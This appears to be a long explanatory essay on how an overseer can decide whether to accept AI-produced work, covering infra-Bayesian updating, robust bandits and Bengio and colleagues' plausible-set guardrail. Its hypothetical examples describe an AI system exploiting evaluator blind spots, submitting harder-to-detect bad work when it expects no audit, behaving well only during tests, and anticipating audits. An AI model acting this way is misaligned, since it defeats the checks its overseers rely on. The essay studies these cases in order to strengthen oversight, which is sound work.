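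Suppose an overseer has a uniform prior and its hypotheses all assume a fixed f. The evaluator catches 100 bad pieces in a row, then the system finds a blind spot and every later bad piece gets through. Even if the overseer learns of each miss at once, it keeps accepting passed work until nine bad pieces have got through. After 1,000 catches in a row, it would keep accepting until 93 had got through, because the longer clean record makes it slower to respond to the change in f.

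An infra-Bayesian learner can learn some property of the environment and leave the rest open. In Diffractor's example, every other bit of a sequence is 0. A learner may never be able to predict the remaining bits, but it can still learn and use this regularity. Its hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which every other bit is 0. Similarly, an overseer's hypothesis might be that f is at most 2% for ordinary coding errors, with no limit on f for security flaws. This hypothesis can be true however cleverly the system chooses its security flaws.

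*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes a doctor who sets the doses of several medicines each month for a patient with three symptoms. Studies have established how two of the symptoms depend on the doses, apart from a few constants that differ between patients. The third depends on the patient's history in a way nobody understands. The doctor can learn the constants and assume the worst case for the third symptom.

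The theory weakens the realizability assumption. One of the learner's hypotheses must still be true, but it doesn't have to describe the environment completely.

### Affine measures and infradistributions

Diffractor uses a coin toss to show why a set of distributions isn't enough. You see a fair coin land and then say "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments, and you have no probabilities for them:

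- In the first, you earn 1 if you name the side that landed and 0 if you don't.
- In the second, you earn 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever you say. If it lands heads, you earn 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

The coin lands heads. Either answer could now earn 0 or 1, so the maxmin rule ranks them equally. But if the coin had landed tails, you would have said "tails" and earned 1 in the first environment or 0.5 in the second. Each side had a probability of one half, so the tails case adds 0.5 to the value of your whole plan in the first environment and 0.25 in the second.

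| Answer after heads | First environment | Second environment | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

Saying "tails" is therefore better, as you would have concluded before the toss. To reach the same conclusion afterwards, you have to remember the reward each environment would have given under the outcome that didn't happen.

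An affine measure stores this amount. It consists of a probability measure μ, a weight λ and a constant b, neither of which is negative in the simplest version of the theory. It values a payoff as follows:

value = λ × (expected payoff under μ) + b

An infradistribution is a closed convex set of affine measures. Its lower expectation of a payoff is the smallest value any member gives that payoff. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, and the lower expectation must be 0 for a payoff that is always 0 and 1 for a payoff that is always 1. If every member has scale λ = 1 and offset b = 0, the infradistribution is an ordinary credal set.

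*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to combine infradistributions. A classical mixture averages them using probabilities, while a Knightian mixture puts all their members into one set without using probabilities.

Suppose f is at most 5% if a vendor has left its system unchanged and at most 50% if the vendor has replaced it. An overseer who gives replacement a 5% chance can use a classical mixture. The highest mean f is then 7.25%, and the lowest value of "accept if passed" in the acceptance example is +0.13. An overseer who has no idea how likely replacement is must use a Knightian mixture, which reduces that lowest value to −4.1.

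A classical mixture also helps with the catastrophe that the overseer can't influence, which made every option worth −100 under maxmin. If the overseer assigns this catastrophe a probability of 1%, the value of every option falls by the same amount, and auditing is again better than declining or accepting.

### Updating on the evaluator that might reverse its reports

When a report arrives, the overseer updates each affine measure. It first removes every outcome in which the evaluator would have reported something else, then adds to b the payoff that its plan would have earned in those outcomes.

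In the reversing-evaluator case, where 60% of the work is good and the chance of a reversal, r, is between 0.1 and 0.9, the best plan was to accept every piece. Converting the payoffs to the scale from 0 to 1 gives 1 for accepting good work, 0 for accepting bad work and 0.5 for declining. After a "good" report, the two extreme members are:

| r | Weight λ | Chance of good work | Constant b | Value of accepting | Value of declining |
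|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Accepting has a lowest value of 0.60 and declining has a lowest value of 0.35, so the overseer accepts. On the original scale, these values are 0.2 and −0.3. After a "bad" report, the figures for the two values of r are swapped. This leaves the lowest values unchanged, so the overseer accepts again.

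The constant matters most when r is 0.9. A piece that the evaluator labels good is then probably bad, but the pieces it labels bad are probably good, and the plan would have accepted those too. An overseer that updates each distribution by Bayes' rule alone leaves out the gains from accepting them.

Finally, the overseer rescales the set to restore the conditions on payoffs of 0 and 1. Accepting is then worth 0.93 and declining 0.50, so their order doesn't change. If the set has only one member, the constant adds the same amount to every option, and the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

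The overseer no longer needs an outside commitment, because its own decision rule selects the planned action when the report arrives. But it must have found the right plan first. If it had planned to decline after "bad", the update would use different constants. Accepting after "good" would then have a lowest value of 0.35, against 0.50 for declining, so the overseer would decline. The update makes later decisions agree with the plan for the other branch, whether or not that plan was good.

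As under a fixed plan, the overseer accepts pieces that the evaluator called bad and earns only 0.2, the same as if it ignored the evaluator. To do better, it has to learn something about r.

### Robust bandits

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees only the result of the arm it chose. An overseer faces such a problem when deciding which evaluator to consult on each piece of work. Ordinary stochastic bandits assume that each arm has a fixed distribution of results. Kosoy replaced that distribution with a credal set and called the new problem an imprecise bandit, now known as a robust bandit.

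The game begins when an adversary picks a true hypothesis h* from a class that the learner knows, without revealing which one it picked. Each round then has three steps:

1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. The adversary picks any distribution that h* allows for x.
3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and receives a reward that depends on the arm and the outcome.

For an overseer, x is the evaluator it consults, h* is a partial description of all the evaluators, and the adversary supplies whatever h* leaves open. The learner's regret after T rounds is:

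guaranteed value of x = lowest expected reward over the distributions that h* allows for x
V* = highest guaranteed value of any arm
regret = T × V* − expected total reward

Suppose the true hypothesis allows f to be anywhere up to 1/6 for evaluator A and up to 5% for evaluator B. In the acceptance example, the guaranteed value is −0.81 for relying on A and 0.355 for relying on B, so V* is 0.355 and the benchmark over 1,000 pieces is 355. If B's f is really 2% throughout, an overseer that always relies on B earns 655, and its regret is 355 − 655 = −300. If A never misses anything, the overseer could have earned 855 with A, but the difference of 200 doesn't count as regret.

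Kosoy calls this a weaker notion of regret, and the weakness is deliberate. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites an earlier impossibility result showing that, for some problems with many steps, regret measured against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

The benchmark can be more demanding than it looks because several hypotheses can be true at once. If the class also contains the hypothesis that A never misses, and this is true, a learner with low regret under every hypothesis has to earn close to 0.855 per piece. Appel and Kosoy conclude that such a learner will exploit an environment that isn't hostile, to the extent that its hypotheses describe the opportunity.

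### How fast a learner can do this, and at what computing cost

Kosoy proved that regret over T pieces can be kept from growing faster than about √T for a class of hypotheses similar to those of linear bandits, where rewards depend linearly on the arm. At that rate, the average shortfall per piece falls in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many pieces.

Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to many other kinds of hypothesis. They measure how much regret a learner must accept while it still can't tell its hypotheses apart, and use this to determine which classes of hypotheses allow regret to grow no faster than T raised to some fixed power less than 1. In the linear case, they also reduced the regret bound's dependence on the number of unknown parameters from quadratic to linear. For decisions that unfold over several steps with a finite number of states, they again obtained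 a regret bound of order √T, where earlier work had T^(2/3). They didn't try to make their algorithms computationally efficient.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) presents a learner for one linear case that achieves √T regret up to logarithmic factors. It runs in polynomial time, so its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The set of arms and the set of outcomes are each a ball (a disc, the interior of a sphere, or the equivalent in more dimensions). The reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome. A further condition rules out equations whose solutions barely touch the edge of the outcome ball.

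In Kosoy's simplified traffic example, such an equation describes a neighbourhood whose residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips. An observer can learn this total but not how it splits between the beach and the cinema, which nobody can predict. An overseer might similarly know that an evaluator's total number of misses is stable without knowing how the misses divide between trivial and serious flaws.

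Kosoy and Pathak's learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arm and average outcome it has found possible so far. A simple version works in blocks:

1. It picks the arm with the highest guaranteed value according to the ellipsoid, or an arm about which the ellipsoid implies nothing possible.
2. It plays that arm n times and averages the outcomes.
3. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

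Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so only about log n enlargements can occur. In every other block, the learner earns almost what it expected. Its total regret is therefore roughly n + T/√n. Setting n to T^(2/3) minimizes this regret, at about T^(2/3). The better version ends a block as soon as the average becomes surprising enough, which reduces regret to about √T. Over a million rounds, the two versions' regrets are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

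Kosoy and Pathak proved the weaker regret bound mostly by themselves. They report that GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T using their accumulated notes, and that AI models drafted the appendix proofs from notes and guidelines the two researchers supplied. No regret bound for this problem can grow more slowly than √T, because that limit was already known for ordinary linear bandits, which are a special case.

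Small changes to the problem make it much harder to compute:

| Change to the linear case | What Kosoy and Pathak show |
|---|---|
| None | Polynomial time, regret about √T |
| The arms form a simplex | Polynomial time, regret about √T |
| The arms form a general polytope | NP-hard |
| The outcomes form a simplex | NP-hard |
| Hypotheses use more complicated (trilinear) equations | NP-hard |

An NP-hard problem has no known method that solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists think none exists. Here, finding the best arm is NP-hard even when the learner already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which that step is easy but learning is still hard.

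The fourth row of the table matters to an overseer because probabilities over several categories of result form a simplex. The acceptance example has four categories, since each piece is good or bad and passes or fails. The hardness result concerns how computing time grows as a problem gets larger, so it is no obstacle with four categories, but it could be for an overseer that tracks hundreds of kinds of flaw.

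An overseer choosing among a few evaluators can use Exp3, a standard method, instead of the new algorithm. With finitely many arms, a robust bandit reduces to an adversarial bandit, for which Exp3 has regret of about √T over T rounds. The new algorithm is useful for continuous choices, such as how to divide a review budget among evaluators and kinds of work.

Both methods assume that the learner observes its reward. An overseer often won't know whether a piece it accepted was bad, or will find out much later. Kosoy and Pathak mention a related field, partial monitoring, in which the learner's signal needn't reveal its reward, but their guarantee doesn't cover that case.

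### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles problems with a finite number of outcomes and no lasting states. The agent stores only the corner points of its infradistribution, because the worst case can always be found at one of them. As a check, they gave it a single affine measure in four ordinary two-armed bandits, and it made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

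The next test was a bandit with two arms that each give a reward of 1 or 0. The first arm gives 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change at every step, perhaps because of an adversary. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its expected reward may fall short of the better arm's by up to 0.3 per pull, compared with up to 0.5 for an agent that always pulls the first arm.

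This is weak evidence for the theory, because the Bayesian agents that did worse had priors concentrated on single corners of the range. Aryal and colleagues point out that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. So would an agent using minimax regret. Aryal and colleagues make the narrower claim that the intervals don't imply a particular prior, so a Bayesian agent has to add an assumption to the problem.

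The trap bandit is a better test because the agents can learn in it. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, nothing else can happen. In a risky world, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is which but none for whether the world is risky, while the Bayesian agents have probabilities for both. A greedy agent picks the arm that currently looks best, while a Thompson sampling agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true.

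| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 | 125 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950 |
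| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

A Bayesian agent that wrongly assumes traps are rare performs very poorly, while one with the right prior performs as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When traps are rare, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about a hundred times the greedy Bayesian agent's.

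The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe each time an agent pulls the trapped arm. Each such pull then has an expected regret of 9.6. In the typical run, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the trapped arm once and the misled greedy agent pulled it more than sixty times. In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100, so it never discovered that the better arm was safe.

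On the same figures, a Bayesian agent that knows which arm pays more will avoid that arm if it thinks the chance of a risky world is above 4%:

0.7 − 10 × (chance of a risky world) < 0.3

A 5% prior on the world being risky, though still badly wrong when 99% of worlds are risky, would have been enough for the Bayesian agent to start cautiously. The experiment shows that an agent without a prior avoids the damage a very overconfident prior can do, but not that it does better than a Bayesian who takes a large loss moderately seriously.

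### When the system anticipates the overseer's policy

In the trap bandit, the trap is there whatever the agent does. An AI system, however, may change its behaviour based on how it expects the overseer to decide. Researchers call an environment policy-dependent if it responds to the agent's policy as well as to the actions the agent takes.

Take the overseer that can rely on the evaluator or pay for a full audit worth a sure 0.3 per piece. Suppose the system submits only bad work that the evaluator will catch (f = 0) when it expects an audit, and bad work that is harder to detect (f = 1/6) when it doesn't. It knows what share q of pieces the overseer audits but not which ones, and it expects an audit on the same share of pieces, chosen at random. Then:

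value of relying = q × 0.855 + (1 − q) × (−0.81)
value of the whole policy = q × 0.3 + (1 − q) × (value of relying)

| Share audited | Value of auditing a piece | Value of relying on the evaluator | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| 2/3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5/6 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.855 | 0.30 |

The best policy is to audit five of every six pieces. But an overseer that compares the two actions while treating f as fixed will find that relying on the evaluator yields 0.58 and auditing only 0.30. It will audit less, the system will respond, and the advantage of relying on the evaluator will disappear when the overseer audits two of every three pieces.

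A policy is ratifiable if its actions still look best to an agent that has settled on it. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by James Bell and others that agents which learn the values of individual actions can converge only to ratifiable policies, and may not converge to the best one. In the example, the best policy isn't ratifiable.

Infra-Bayesian theory evaluates whole policies. One method, which Diffractor calls the Nirvana trick, uses the fact that the worst case depends on the policy. Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem illustrates this. A clear box holds $1. A closed box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the closed box alone or both boxes.

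If its set contains only "full" and "empty", a maxmin agent takes both boxes, which guarantees $1, whereas the closed box alone guarantees nothing. The Nirvana trick attaches a predicted choice to each possible environment and gives the agent an enormous reward if it chooses anything else, so an environment with a mistaken prediction can never be the worst case. Taking only the closed box is then worth $10 and taking both is worth $1, so the agent takes only the closed box.

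Diffractor describes two versions. One gives an infinite reward, which covers every problem of this type but makes the mathematics ugly. The other gives a reward of 1 at every later step, which is more elegant and fits better with learning theory but covers fewer problems. A theorem in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* connects the best policy in the translated problem to the best policy in the original under a condition called pseudocausality. This roughly means that the environment doesn't respond to what the agent would have done in a situation that never arises. A system could violate this condition by withholding work it predicts the overseer would reject, since the overseer never gets a chance to prove the prediction wrong.

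In Aryal and colleagues' simulation, the agent took only the closed box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate and both boxes when it was less accurate. This is optimal because the two choices have the same expected payoff at 55%. The agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. An agent following evidential decision theory, which treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction, also takes only the closed box. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore does better here only in comparison with an agent following causal decision theory, which treats the boxes' contents as fixed and takes both.

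Robust bandits cover some strategic behaviour without the trick. The adversary can react to everything that has happened so far, and it picks its distribution after seeing the learner's arm. The guarantee therefore holds even if the system knows which evaluator will check each piece of work, as long as it can't push the evaluators outside the limits set by the true hypothesis.

### Where the hypotheses come from, and which ignorance to be cautious about

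Given that proviso, the most obvious objection is that the theory doesn't show the overseer which limits a capable system can't break. If every hypothesis in the class includes a false limit, the guarantee doesn't apply, just as a Bayesian guarantee doesn't apply when every hypothesis is wrong. Appel and Kosoy reply that partial descriptions may be much easier to specify and learn than complete ones. Their example is a household robot, which can have ordinary probabilities for how objects move and only a set of possibilities for what people will do.

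The reply is reasonable, but vague hypotheses give only weak guarantees. Similarly, no number of clean tests was enough when too much of the future bad work could differ from the test pieces. The overseer needs limits that are loose enough to be true but tight enough to be useful, and must find them through the same testing and judgement as before.

Scaling up is also difficult. Aryal and colleagues' agent works with small sets of hypotheses, and they say that continuous states, large hypothesis classes and function approximation (such as by neural networks) remain open problems. Their regret bounds are also linear, so the average shortfall needn't shrink with experience as it does at the √T rate. Kosoy and Pathak's learner achieves the √T rate but needs the linear structure. An overseer can still apply the update by hand to a problem as small as the reversing-evaluator case.

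The theory also keeps the worst-case rule, so an infra-Bayesian overseer that knows only that f is between 0 and 1/6 declines, like any other maxmin overseer. Soares objected that maxmin treats the world as hostile. Kosoy replied that the mathematical opponent only represents aversion to a risk that nobody can quantify, and Diffractor added that the worst case is a lower bound, which an agent will exceed if there is no adversary. Even if both are right, the cautious agent still gave up reward in the safe trap bandits.

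The overseer can recover some of it by representing its ignorance as separate hypotheses. In the trap bandit, the agent treated "safe" and "risky" as two possibilities within a single hypothesis, so it always planned for the risky one. If they were separate hypotheses in a robust bandit, a learner with low regret under both would have to earn close to 0.7 per pull in a safe world. Kosoy and Pathak's learner is pessimistic about whatever a hypothesis leaves open, but it is optimistic about arms until experience rules that optimism out.

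To earn the 0.7, though, the learner has to pull an arm that might be trapped. If each pull in a risky world has a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of 300 pulls without one is about 5%. A learner that needs that much evidence to rule out a risky world would probably lose 1,000 while gathering it if the world were risky. The √T bounds allow this loss because they limit total regret over many rounds and increase with the size of the largest possible loss. An overseer that can survive its early mistakes can treat the evaluator's reliability as something to learn. If a single bad piece could do irreparable damage, the overseer should include that possibility in every hypothesis and accept the lower reward.

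## Rejecting actions on the most cautious plausible hypothesis

An overseer can also keep a single prior and be cautious only about hypotheses that the evidence hasn't yet made very unlikely. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that works this way, checking an AI system's actions one at a time and blocking the risky ones.

They imagine a committee of wise people with different theories. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' forecasts can underestimate the risk if the member with the correct theory is in a minority that expects harm. Using the most alarmed member's forecast never underestimates the risk, but it lets any member block any action. The guardrail uses the most alarmed forecast among the members whose theories still fit the evidence well enough.

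### The rejection rule and its bounds

Each hypothesis assigns a probability of harm to a proposed action. The overseer gives every hypothesis a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule to get posterior weights. It then ranks the hypotheses from heaviest to lightest and keeps hypothesis h in the plausible set if:

posterior weight of h ≥ α × (total posterior weight of h and all hypotheses ranked above it)

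It rejects the action if:

max over the plausible set of P(harm | action, h) > C

C is the highest probability of harm that the overseer will accept. The threshold α, between 0 and 1, sets how improbable a hypothesis must become before the overseer ignores it. At α = 1 only the most probable hypothesis remains, and smaller values of α keep more hypotheses.

The main bound allows observations to depend on each other, as they do when a system changes its behaviour over time. Let δ be the chance of failure that the overseer will tolerate. If

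α < δ × (prior weight of the true hypothesis)

then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis is always in the plausible set, so the highest harm probability in the set is never below the true one. The proof treats 1 divided by the true hypothesis's posterior weight as the price of a share. This price never rises on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. The guarantee covers every moment at once, so the overseer can look at the results after each test and stop when it likes. The binomial bound used earlier assumes that the overseer fixed the number of tests in advance.

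For independent observations from one fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues have a rule that doesn't use α. The overseer finds the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability, and rejects the action if that hypothesis gives a harm probability above C. The true hypothesis eventually has more posterior weight than any rival, and from then on a rival can have the highest product only if it gives a higher harm probability than the true hypothesis does. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations this takes.

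Both results need a list of hypotheses that is finite or countable and that gives the truth some prior weight.

### Three accounts of one evaluator

For an overseer, the hypotheses are accounts of how reliable the evaluator is, and harm means accepting a bad piece. In the acceptance example, C is the break-even share of bad pieces, 1/101, so the overseer does not accept a piece if any account in the plausible set has f above 0.0855. If the only alternative is to decline, this is the maxmin rule applied to the plausible set.

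Suppose the overseer considers three accounts and the evaluator catches ten bad pieces out of ten.

| Account | f | Prior weight | Weight after ten catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2% | 50% | 86.3% |
| Weak | 1/6 | 40% | 13.7% |
| Blind | 1/2 | 10% | 0.02% |

The average f is now 4.0%, which makes "accept if passed" worth +0.45, so an ordinary Bayesian accepts. The guardrail's answer depends on α.

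| α | Accounts kept | Lowest value if bad work loses 100 | Lowest value if bad work loses 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Sound | +0.66 | +0.76 |
| 1% | Sound, weak | −0.81 | +0.02 |
| 0.01% | All three | −4.1 | −1.6 |

When accepting bad work loses 100, the decision changes at α = 13.7%, where the weak account enters the set. When it loses 50, including the weak account doesn't change the decision, and the change comes only at about 0.02%, where the blind account enters.

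For a 95% guarantee whichever account is true, the overseer needs α below 0.05 × 10% = 0.5%. The weak account then leaves the set after 32 catches without a miss. If the next test is a miss, the weak account's share rises from 0.4% to 3.6% and the account returns to the set.

Setting α this way requires the overseer to know the prior weight of a hypothesis it can't identify. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which introduced this kind of plausible set, advises setting α a few orders of magnitude below that weight and admits that someone has to estimate it. If the list of hypotheses is short, the overseer can use the smallest weight on it, as above.

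The same proof supports a simpler test that keeps each account as long as its posterior weight is at least δ times its prior weight. This test gives the 95% guarantee without an estimate of the true account's weight.

| Rule, with the three accounts above | Clean catches before accepting | Chance of that record if f is 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the accounts | 3 | 58% |
| Highest product of weight and harm | 12 | 11% |
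| Keep accounts above 5% of their own prior weight | 23 | 1.5% |
| Plausible set, α just under 0.5% | 32 | 0.3% |

The overseer learns quickly from a short list of values of f because the list has none between 2% and 1/6. If it instead spreads its prior evenly over 1,001 values, from 0 to 100% in steps of 0.1%, it needs more than 80 clean catches for the same guarantee, compared with 34 under the binomial bound. The number is higher partly because the overseer is free to stop at any time.

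### Compared with a credal set

Like the sets in Walley's model, the plausible set narrows as evidence accumulates, but it works better with a fallible reviewer. An overseer that started from near-ignorance learned nothing from the reports of a reviewer who is right 99% of the time. Here, those reports shift the weights almost as much as results known for certain, because no account starts with a weight arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

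The drawback is that the overseer has to supply a prior, which sets built without one were meant to make unnecessary. Suppose it had given the three accounts 95%, 4% and 1%. After the same ten catches, the weak account's share would be 0.8%. At α = 1%, the overseer would drop that account and accept the action, whereas with the original weights it would decline.

The overseer could keep the weak account in the set by lowering α along with the smallest prior weight. Testing each account against its own prior weight does this automatically, since the weak account would still have about a fifth of its original weight. Neither remedy helps if the overseer never listed the weak account. A precise prior does less damage here than it does under averaging, but it still determines which dangers the overseer can notice.

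### Experiments with an exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit with ten arms, each with ten yes-or-no features that the agent could see. A hidden string of ten zeros and ones determined which features contributed to the reward, so there were 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses. Each arm's rewards had a variance of 1. If a reward exceeded a fixed limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so pursuing reward was dangerous. The limit was roughly the expected average reward of the best arm. Each of 10,000 episodes lasted at most 25 pulls and ended early if the guardrail rejected every arm.

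When C was small, the agent almost never died under a guardrail that was given the true hypothesis, and never died under one that averaged over the hypotheses. At larger values of C, the agent often died under the averaging guardrail. The plausible-set guardrail with α near 1 rejected few actions, and the agent also died often. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything, and the agent earned little. With intermediate values of α, it did about as well as averaging, sometimes slightly better or worse. The product rule was about as cautious as the plausible set with a small α, although its assumption of independent data was false here.

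Even with the cheating guardrail, the agent often died at C = 0.1. An agent that took a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls would die in about 93% of episodes. C limits the risk of each action, not the total risk, so an overseer that accepts thousands of pieces has to account for the total when choosing C.

A second test measured how often the highest harm probability in the plausible set was at least as high as the true one. With 1,024 hypotheses, the theorem gives no guarantee once α is above about 0.1%, but the estimates were usually high enough even at much larger values. That good overall result came from safer actions. For actions whose true chance of harm was 50%, a large α usually gave too low an estimate. An overseer should therefore check such a guardrail separately on the most dangerous work.

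These problems were small enough for exact calculation. With realistic hypotheses, estimating the posterior weights is hard, and finding the plausible set is much harder. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio hopes to train neural networks to make these estimates, and argues that more computing power would then make the guardrail safer. He also lists what could go wrong, including an agent that learns to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

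### Accounts that testing can't remove

We can add a fourth account, in which the evaluator performs like the sound one in tests but passes every bad piece afterwards. We give it a prior weight of 1%, taken from the sound account. Both accounts predict the same test results, so further catches don't change the ratio between their weights, and the fourth account's share of the total settles at 2%. A 95% guarantee that covers this account needs α below 0.05%, which is far less than 2%, so the account never leaves the set. The lowest value of "accept if passed" therefore stays at −9.1, and the overseer always declines. An overseer that averaged over the accounts would end up with a mean f of about 4% and accept.

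Bengio and colleagues list this kind of overcaution first among their open problems, but such systems also depend on hypotheses like the fourth account for their safety. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an earlier pessimistic agent that relies on them. It selects world models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches β. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case value across those models. It hands the decision to a mentor, such as a trusted person, if the mentor seems likely to do much better or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

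For any event that has never happened and isn't too complex to compute, the agent's list includes an alarming model. This model matches the true world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Past data can't count against it, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it in mind and avoids the event. Cohen and Hutter prove that:

probability that the agent never causes the event first ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (prior weight of the alarming model)

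If β is 99.9% and the alarming model has a prior weight of 1%, the probability is at least 90%. Nobody has to define the event in advance, but the true world must again be on the agent's list. In the long run, the agent also does at least as well as its mentor and almost stops asking for help. However, Cohen concedes in a forum post about the agent that it is definitely not tractable, and that he doesn't know how useful it would be at a clearly safe level of pessimism.

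Asking for help can make extreme caution practical. In a toy example from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, an imitator learned to choose restaurants for a travel agency's fussy clients. It had about half a million models of the human agent it was copying and an α of 10^−14. It chose each option with the lowest probability that any plausible model gave, and consulted the human with the remaining probability. Over 20 runs, it asked an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, or about 4% of the occasions when a client needed a recommendation. No client left, though the example was designed so that the imitator's models included the true one.

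An overseer can use a trusted reviewer in the same way, provided the reviewer checks work from actual use. Once tests have removed the weak and blind accounts, if the reviewer fully audits 35 randomly chosen pieces that passed and finds them all good, that would remove the fourth account too. These audits wouldn't remove a fifth account on which the system recognises which pieces the overseer will audit.

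### Whether the guarantee assumes what it should prove

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note submitted to LessWrong in 2026, objects to the assumption that the list of hypotheses includes the true one. The site automatically rejected the note under a rule against text written with the help of language models, so it carries little authority, but the objection is worth answering. The note argues that if the true hypothesis is missing, the guarantee lapses completely, with no "graceful degradation". It also argues that confirming the true hypothesis is on the list would mean confirming that the system's model of the world is adequate, which was the original safety problem.

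The first claim is correct about the theorem but too strong about the method. Bengio and colleagues point out that, with independent data, the posterior concentrates on the listed hypotheses whose predictions are closest to the truth. Among the three accounts, the sound one is closest if the true f is below about 7.1%, and the weak one is closest if f is somewhat above that. With a loss of 100, the mistakes are harmless, because in the long run the overseer never wrongly accepts and wrongly declines only when f is between 7.1% and 8.55%. But with a loss of 200, the break-even rate falls to 4.3%. If f is 6%, the overseer then settles on the sound account and accepts passed work at an average loss of 0.35 per submitted piece. Whether the method degrades gracefully therefore depends on where the listed accounts lie relative to the break-even rate.

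It does worse when f changes, as in the earlier case where the system found a blind spot after 100 catches. With the three fixed accounts and α just under 0.5%, the overseer keeps accepting until six bad pieces have got through, even if it learns of each one immediately. If it averaged over the same accounts, it would keep accepting until eight had got through. The plausible set reacts only slightly faster because none of its accounts allows f to change.

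The second claim, that the argument is circular, is mistaken. Assuming that the truth is somewhere on a list is much weaker than knowing which entry it is, and the theorem derives a limit on harm from the weaker assumption. That assumption may be hard to check, but this doesn't make the argument circular. An overseer can also make the assumption more plausible by adding accounts to the list, including very pessimistic ones. But accounts that agree with every test result, like the fourth one, then block acceptance until the overseer finds evidence that bears on them or decides that they don't belong on the list, which no theorem about updating can settle.

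Infra-Bayesian theory weakens the assumption that a single hypothesis gets everything right, and Bengio and colleagues would like to do the same. They suggest deriving bounds from partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong, but they leave this as an open problem.

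## What worst-case rules cost in usefulness

An overseer can make a panel stricter by accepting a piece of work only if every evaluator passes it. Suppose each evaluator passes 95% of good work, as in the acceptance example, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that ten evaluators all pass a good piece is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The panel therefore rejects about 40% of good work, compared with 5% for a single evaluator.

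Adding evaluators is still worthwhile at first, because they catch bad work. The table shows the average value per submitted piece when the overseer accepts only work that the whole panel passes.

| Evaluators | Good work accepted | Bad work accepted if f = 1/6 | Value if f = 1/6 | Value if f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 16.7% | −0.81 | +0.86 |
| 2 | 90% | 2.8% | +0.53 | +0.81 |
| 3 | 86% | 0.5% | +0.73 | +0.77 |
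| 4 | 81% | 0.1% | +0.73 | +0.73 |
| 10 | 60% | almost none | +0.54 | +0.54 |

Three evaluators catch nearly all the bad work, and a panel of ten is worth about as much as a panel of two. If the evaluators all miss the same bad pieces but wrongly reject different good ones, ten evaluators would be worth less than one (−1.13 compared with −0.81 at f = 1/6).

### The price of caution

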